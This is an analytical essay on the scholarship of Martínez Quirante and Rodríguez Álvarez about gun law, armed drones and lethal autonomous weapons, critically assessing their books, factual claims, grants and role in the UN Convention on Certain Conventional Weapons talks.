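Martínez-Quirante reads *Heller* and *McDonald* as allowing Americans any weapon they consider necessary for their safety, even automatic weapons in some states. *Heller* does not go nearly that far. The majority held that the right to bear arms covers weapons in common use for lawful purposes and excludes "dangerous and unusual" ones, and it accepted that governments may ban military rifles such as the M-16. Congress has required owners to register machine guns since 1934, and civilians cannot buy one made after May 1986. Bombs and grenades must also be registered, so most drones with an explosive charge would have to be too. A drone that kept firing after a single command might well count as a machine gun, because the law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot with a single function of the trigger.

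Her worry has some basis in the common-use test, because the test depends on how many people already own a weapon. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the Court said that the right to bear arms can extend to weapons that did not exist at the founding. Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate opinion, argued that stun guns were protected partly because some 200,000 civilians owned them. If armed drones sold widely before anyone banned them, their owners could make the same argument, which is a good reason to legislate early, as she recommends.

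Her model is a 2018 ruling in which a federal judge upheld Massachusetts' ban on AR-15 rifles. She treats it as a ruling on automatic weapons, but the civilian AR-15 fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. The precedent is also less secure than she suggests. An appeals court upheld the ban in 2019 using a method that the Supreme Court later rejected in *Bruen*. The appeals court upheld the ban again in 2025 under the new test, but the Supreme Court's pending case on state and local bans could change that.

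Before her book came out, Congress had already banned flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the Federal Aviation Administration's permission. The ban is in section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 and carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. She writes that it is surprising the agency has not seen the danger, yet she discusses section 349 of the same Act, on hobby drones, in a footnote. She does not mention the ban in 2021 either. The ban has gaps, since it covers flying an armed drone but not owning one, and a fine will not deter a murderer. Some states are stricter, including Wisconsin, which in 2014 made it a felony to operate an armed drone.

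American judges have also ruled on guns rigged to fire in the owner's absence. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple whose shotgun trap had wounded a trespasser in an empty farmhouse. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), California's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had wired a pistol to his garage door, where it shot a teenage burglar. The court said that "deadly mechanical devices are without mercy or discretion", which is very close to the argument she made 45 years later. She does not cite these cases, although they would support her argument better than the German airliner judgment does. They also make it doubtful that the castle doctrine would protect the owner of an autonomous guard drone. The owner could reply that software, unlike a wire, can distinguish a burglar from a firefighter, and a court would then have to decide how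 reliably it does so.

Private individuals and groups have put weapons on drones, but the known cases don't look much like self-defence. In 2015 a Connecticut teenager posted a video of a drone firing a handgun. In 2020 a Pennsylvania man received five years in prison after prosecutors said he had used a drone to drop explosives near a former girlfriend's home. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a Tennessee man and accused him of planning to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electricity substation. Mexican cartels drop bombs from commercial drones. These cases confirm that cheap drones are dangerous in private hands, but they involve human pilots and mostly explosives, and the Second Amendment was not the deciding issue in any of them.

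Her fear that surveillance drones will lead to armed ones has somewhat better support. She pointed to a plan in Louisville, Kentucky, to link drones to microphones that detect gunfire, and thought drones that shoot were a short step from there. In June 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a Taser drone to stop school shootings. It paused the project within days, after most of its ethics board resigned. The drone would have been non-lethal, and a human operator would have decided when to fire.

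### The weapons course and later work

Martínez Quirante teaches the subject in much the same order. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's 2026/27 guide to her weapons course starts with the two models of the state, followed by the Second Amendment and the castle doctrine, the European directive, and Spain's rules on guns and knives. The fifth topic is lethal autonomous weapons and the campaign to stop them, and the last is explosives. The reading list includes her gun book alongside books on autonomous weapons, so the course presents autonomous weapons as one more type of weapon that the authorities must decide whether to permit.

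Since 2021, her writing without Rodríguez Álvarez has been less about autonomous weapons. Martinez Quirante and Padrós Reig (2022), in the first volume of the *Journal of Human Security and Global Law*, call human security and the "risk society" two sides of the same coin. Her main solo work of these years appears to be the December 2025 article on hunting guns. She does not discuss autonomous weapons there, but she explains more clearly than in 2019 what she thinks discretion is for.

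Spain's 1992 public security law made all gun licensing restrictive, "especially" for self-defence weapons. The 2015 law left out "especially", so the restriction now seems to cover only self-defence weapons. In the article, Martínez Quirante argues that officials should still treat a hunting licence as a privilege. She compares it to a concession, by which the state lets someone exercise one of its own powers. The licence depends on the holder's fitness, lasts five years, and can end early if the holder becomes unreliable. She thinks officials should refuse a licence if they cannot find out enough about the applicant.

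She also criticises judges who order the authorities to grant a licence when they could send the case back for a new decision, and asks the courts for "reasonable deference". This is in tension with her case against autonomous weapons, in which she argues that discretion is acceptable because courts can review it. Both positions are cautious about weapons, since officials can refuse a gun more easily when courts defer to them, and strict review makes it harder for them to hand a lethal decision to a machine.

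## The partnership with Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez

Martínez Quirante wrote both of her books on autonomous weapons with Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez, her former doctoral student, who had worked on technology and cities. According to Revista IDEES, he took a master's degree in international relations, specialising in peace and security, at IBEI, a graduate institute in Barcelona. He then wrote a doctoral thesis at the UAB, *La civilización ausente* ("The absent civilisation"), dated 3 July 2015. Martínez Quirante supervised it with Anna Garcia Hom and Ramon Jordi Moles Plaza.

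The thesis is based on technological determinism, the view that changes in technology cause most changes in society. Rodríguez Álvarez interviewed politicians and academics in Barcelona, Hamburg, Lisbon and Zapopan, Mexico, about how new technology was changing city government. He also studied how health systems evaluate medical technology. He concluded that ordinary risk assessment fails when the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values and a decision is urgent. He proposed an "anticipatory law", under which public bodies would build forecasting into every level of their work and set up committees to govern new technologies.

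Rodríguez turned his thesis into a book, *La civilización ausente* (2016). (Its imprint is dated February 2016, though the author note in the 2019 book gives 2017.) He dates the research to 2011–2015 and thanks Martínez Quirante, his thesis supervisor, and her own supervisor, Ballbé. The supervision is their earliest known link, and their first joint publications on weapons date from 2018.

Rodríguez Álvarez teaches at EPSI, the security school of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, and has coordinated the Spanish side of Leading Cities, an international network of cities. In the second half of 2022, he and Martínez Quirante ran a university project also called Leading Cities. His university profile lists "green anarchism" among his theoretical approaches, and he directs a journal of animal law. In 2024 he published an article on hunger as a weapon of war.

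### Two editions of one book

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez made their case for a ban in a Spanish book, *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* (2018), and published an expanded English version, *Towards a New AI Race*, the next year. They signed the introduction and first chapter of the Spanish book together, and he signed the second chapter, on technology and society. The third chapter, on law, is almost certainly hers, because she signed the corresponding English chapter, which keeps several of its headings.

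His chapter tells the history of technology as a "tragedy in three acts". In the first, a new technology creates a class of people who know how to use it, such as the scribes of Egypt. In the second, rulers share power with that class because they need it. In the third, either the knowledge spreads, which can make a society more democratic, or a small group takes control of it again. He expects societies to face the same choice with artificial intelligence.

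Some of his examples are weak. He follows the historian Lynn White in tracing feudalism to the stirrup, a theory that medievalists have disputed since the 1960s. He also writes that Archimedes always destroyed his inventions, although ancient historians describe the machines that Archimedes built to defend Syracuse against the Romans. His general point about who controls a technology does not depend on these examples, and it matters for weapons that only a few states and companies can build.

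Rodríguez Álvarez is more careful about the Martens clause, a provision of the Hague Conventions that protects people in war under "the laws of humanity" and the demands of the public conscience where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign against autonomous weapons, argued in 2018 that such weapons would violate the clause. He lists court decisions from Norway in 1946 to Germany in 2004 and finds that none of them treated humanity or public conscience as an independent source of rights. He reads the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules. He puts more weight on criminal responsibility, because war crimes law requires a person who can be held liable when civilians die.

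He also proposes that companies working on military projects should tell users if their data helped develop an algorithm with a military use, and obtain their explicit consent, even if the final product no longer contains the data. This would give companies a reason to stay out of military work, as he intends, but it would be hard to enforce because developers often cannot trace what one person's data contributed to a model. Governments could also keep the projects secret, and he acknowledges that they can answer almost any legal argument by appealing to national security.

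The legal chapter grew most in the English edition, from five sections to ten. Martínez-Quirante added material on whistle-blowers, women in disarmament talks and privately owned armed pocket drones. The Spanish table of contents has no section on private drones, so the part of her argument that draws most on her gun research seems to date from 2019.

In a joint epilogue, Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez offer the International Space Station and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models for cooperation on autonomous weapons. The space station is a poor guide to arms control because its partners shared the cost of something they all wanted, and none had to give up a weapon. The nuclear agency is a closer model, but its inspectors deal with uranium, which they can count and seal. Inspecting autonomous weapons would be harder because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one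 may differ only in their software, which an army can change after the inspectors leave.

### Human-like, neutral and reliable machines

Rodríguez-Álvarez's main addition to the English edition is a critique of the beliefs that artificial intelligence resembles a person, is neutral and is reliable. He thinks companies and lobbies encourage these beliefs so that the public will let machines take over critical decisions.

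Rodríguez-Álvarez's example of false resemblance is Sophia, a talking robot with a woman's face, to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in October 2017. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, called it a puppet. Rodríguez-Álvarez objects to giving machines any legal status designed to protect human dignity, and even to the phrase "machine learning", because it suggests a mind. His objection supports Martínez-Quirante's argument about responsibility, because a commander can more easily blame a weapon that people think of as an agent.

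The two break this rule themselves. In a passage on the Boeing 737 MAX, they borrow the phrase "arrogance of your algorithms" from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, then write that the "arrogant algorithms" of autonomous weapons must also be stopped.

Rodríguez-Álvarez argues that technology is not neutral, citing a 2007 US Federal Reserve report that found lower average credit scores among Black and Hispanic Americans than among white and Asian Americans. A lender's algorithm that also looked at an applicant's friends could indirectly factor in race, since people tend to befriend others of their own race. He concludes that technology only amplifies human will, but in his thesis he held that it can act independently of society. These two views are hard to reconcile, and the books need both but do not explain how they fit together. If technology only amplifies what people want, a treaty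 should concentrate on the people who build and order the weapons, but if it has effects that nobody wants, a ban on the technology makes more sense.

On reliability, he reports the campaign group Big Brother Watch's finding that 95% of the matches British police systems made to a watchlist were wrong. He takes the figure from an article by Noel Sharkey, the chair of ICRAC, who misleadingly called it the average error of recognition. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, 20 of whom are wanted, and wrongly flags one innocent person in every thousand. Even if it identifies all 20, it also flags about 100 innocent people, so more than 80% of its matches are wrong although it classified 99.9% of the crowd correctly. This reading makes the figure more useful to Rodríguez-Álvarez, because if a weapon searched a city for a few fighters among many civilians, most of its targets could still be civilians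 even with a low error rate.

He goes too far in saying that machines make mistakes even more often than people do. That depends on the task, and it is less true now than in 2019. For example, he thought it was extremely complicated for a computer to recognise hate speech because the same words can be harmless in another context, but current language models take context into account.

The Boeing crashes are better evidence. In October 2018 and March 2019, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two 737 MAX aircraft because of a faulty sensor reading, and 346 people died. Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez call MCAS artificial intelligence, but it followed fixed instructions and did not learn. They are right that the pilots lacked real control. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut power to the system, as Boeing advised, but then could not move the tail by hand at the speed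 they were flying. An off switch is therefore not enough for meaningful human control if the operator has no time or means to recover afterwards.

### "Lethal independent weapons systems"

In the Spanish edition, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez propose renaming the most advanced of these weapons "lethal independent weapons systems", or LIWS. They argue that armies have moved from automatic weapons to autonomous ones and will end with independent ones, which would run on general artificial intelligence. They write that continuing to call such weapons "autonomous" would play down the threat.

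They describe independent weapons as able to move to places of their own choosing, select and fire at targets, and create or change their own goals. They want states to ban these weapons in advance, along with any research that leads to them. This proposal applies Rodríguez Álvarez's anticipatory law to arms and combines it with the European precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before they have proof of harm.

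The new name could have weakened the campaign for a treaty, because a state could ban LIWS and keep every system it owned. The two authors cite counts of between 130 and about 300 existing autonomous or partly autonomous systems, and report that engineers agree nobody has yet built a fully independent one. Some governments were already using narrow definitions in this way. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher intent, and in April 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised this definition as out of step with those of other countries. The same month, China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that nobody could switch off and that could learn beyond human expectations.

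In the foreword to both editions, Sharkey counts China among 26 states that support a ban. But China had said it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development.

Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez largely dropped the proposal in the English edition. There they write that independent weapons might arise "in a theoretical scenario" with strong AI, and they now stress that the threat "directly affects our present". The change was an improvement and fits a new section in which they warn against presenting speculation about AI as fact, although they still quote Elon Musk on the danger of an "immortal dictator".

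### The school bus in Yemen

In the Spanish introduction, the two authors say that weapons without meaningful human control are already making terrible mistakes. Their example is the attack of 9 August 2018, in which the Saudi-led coalition killed dozens of children on a bus in Yemen. They attribute it to the SAQR1, a Saudi drone that they call "un verdadero LAWS" (a true LAWS).

The attack was real, but the claim about the drone is wrong. The Red Cross counted 51 dead, including 40 children, after the coalition bombed the bus in a market in Dahyan, in the north of the country. Weapons experts who examined photographs of the fragments for CNN identified an American-made, laser-guided bomb of about 227 kilograms. The coalition's own investigators reported on 1 September that commanders had believed Houthi leaders were on board. They also reported a delay in getting a fighter jet into position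 and a late order not to strike. People chose the target based on bad intelligence, and others failed to stop the attack in time.

The authors also get two smaller details wrong. They say the children were going to a Unicef summer camp, but the children were on an outing from a religious summer school and carried Unicef rucksacks. The authors also say the United Nations considered the attack a war crime. The UN Secretary-General condemned it and called for an investigation, while Human Rights Watch called it an apparent war crime.

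The Spanish book came out in September 2018, weeks after the attack, which may explain the mistake. In the English edition, Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez moved the SAQR1 to a list of weapons "with significant human control", but they still blamed it for the attack. By their own definition, a weapon under such control is not a LAWS. The case also complicates their wider argument, because it shows that human control alone does not protect civilians.

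### Articles and grants

Both author notes in the 2019 book list one joint article by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez, "Technology wars and the military future of AI", published in the journal *IJERMT* in 2018. Martínez Quirante wrote her 2021 paper on the "flight from administrative law" alone.

Since then they have worked together mainly on projects funded by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Rodríguez Álvarez led the first project listed on his university profile, from May to August 2021. Martínez Quirante led the next two, between April 2022 and March 2023, with him as a collaborator. One of these was a "national campaign grant", which suggests that the money paid for work in Spain. Revista IDEES calls Rodríguez Álvarez one of the campaign's promoters there. They jointly led another project from May to November 2025.

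During that last project he published *Por una prohibición de las armas autónomas* ("For a ban on autonomous weapons"), a 20-page report arguing for a binding treaty. His co-author was Pere Brunet Crosa, a computer scientist and peace researcher who had worked on both 2022 grants. Martínez Quirante is not named as an author, so the report is better evidence of his current views than of hers.

### ICRAC and the United Nations talks

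The campaign grew out of a meeting of non-governmental organisations in New York in October 2012, where Sharkey spoke about autonomous weapons. Seven organisations, including ICRAC and Human Rights Watch, then became its leaders and launched it at the British Parliament in April 2013. According to Sharkey's foreword, it had more than 70 member organisations by 2018. Sharkey also writes there that ICRAC is proud to have both authors as members.

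States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) listed Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez in ICRAC's team for the group's April 2018 meeting in Geneva, with Noel Sharkey and four others. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 countries at that meeting, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross, the campaign and academics. It is unclear whether the two went to later meetings.

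In the 2019 book, Martínez-Quirante overstates her and Rodríguez-Álvarez's role when she writes that they are members of the expert group because they belong to ICRAC. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE LAWS)* explains that the group is open to non-governmental organisations, which may be what she meant. But the United Nations lists these organisations' representatives separately from the states in its record of the group's work. ICRAC's delegates could attend and argue their case, but only states could agree to a text or block one.

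The claim does fit how Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez think international law is made. In their joint introduction, they describe officials, citizens' movements and interest groups at the UN as taking part in real "law-making". In the English edition, they write that the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter calls activist groups "the new diplomats". But Slaughter used that phrase for government regulators who deal directly with their foreign counterparts, and those officials have authority that campaigners lack.

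The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. In 2023 its members told the expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. In the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General repeated a call for a binding treaty by 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes the "rolling text" that delegates were revising and a chair's paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase is looser than the campaign's "meaningful human control". It is unclear whether the November 2026 conference agreed to negotiate a treaty.
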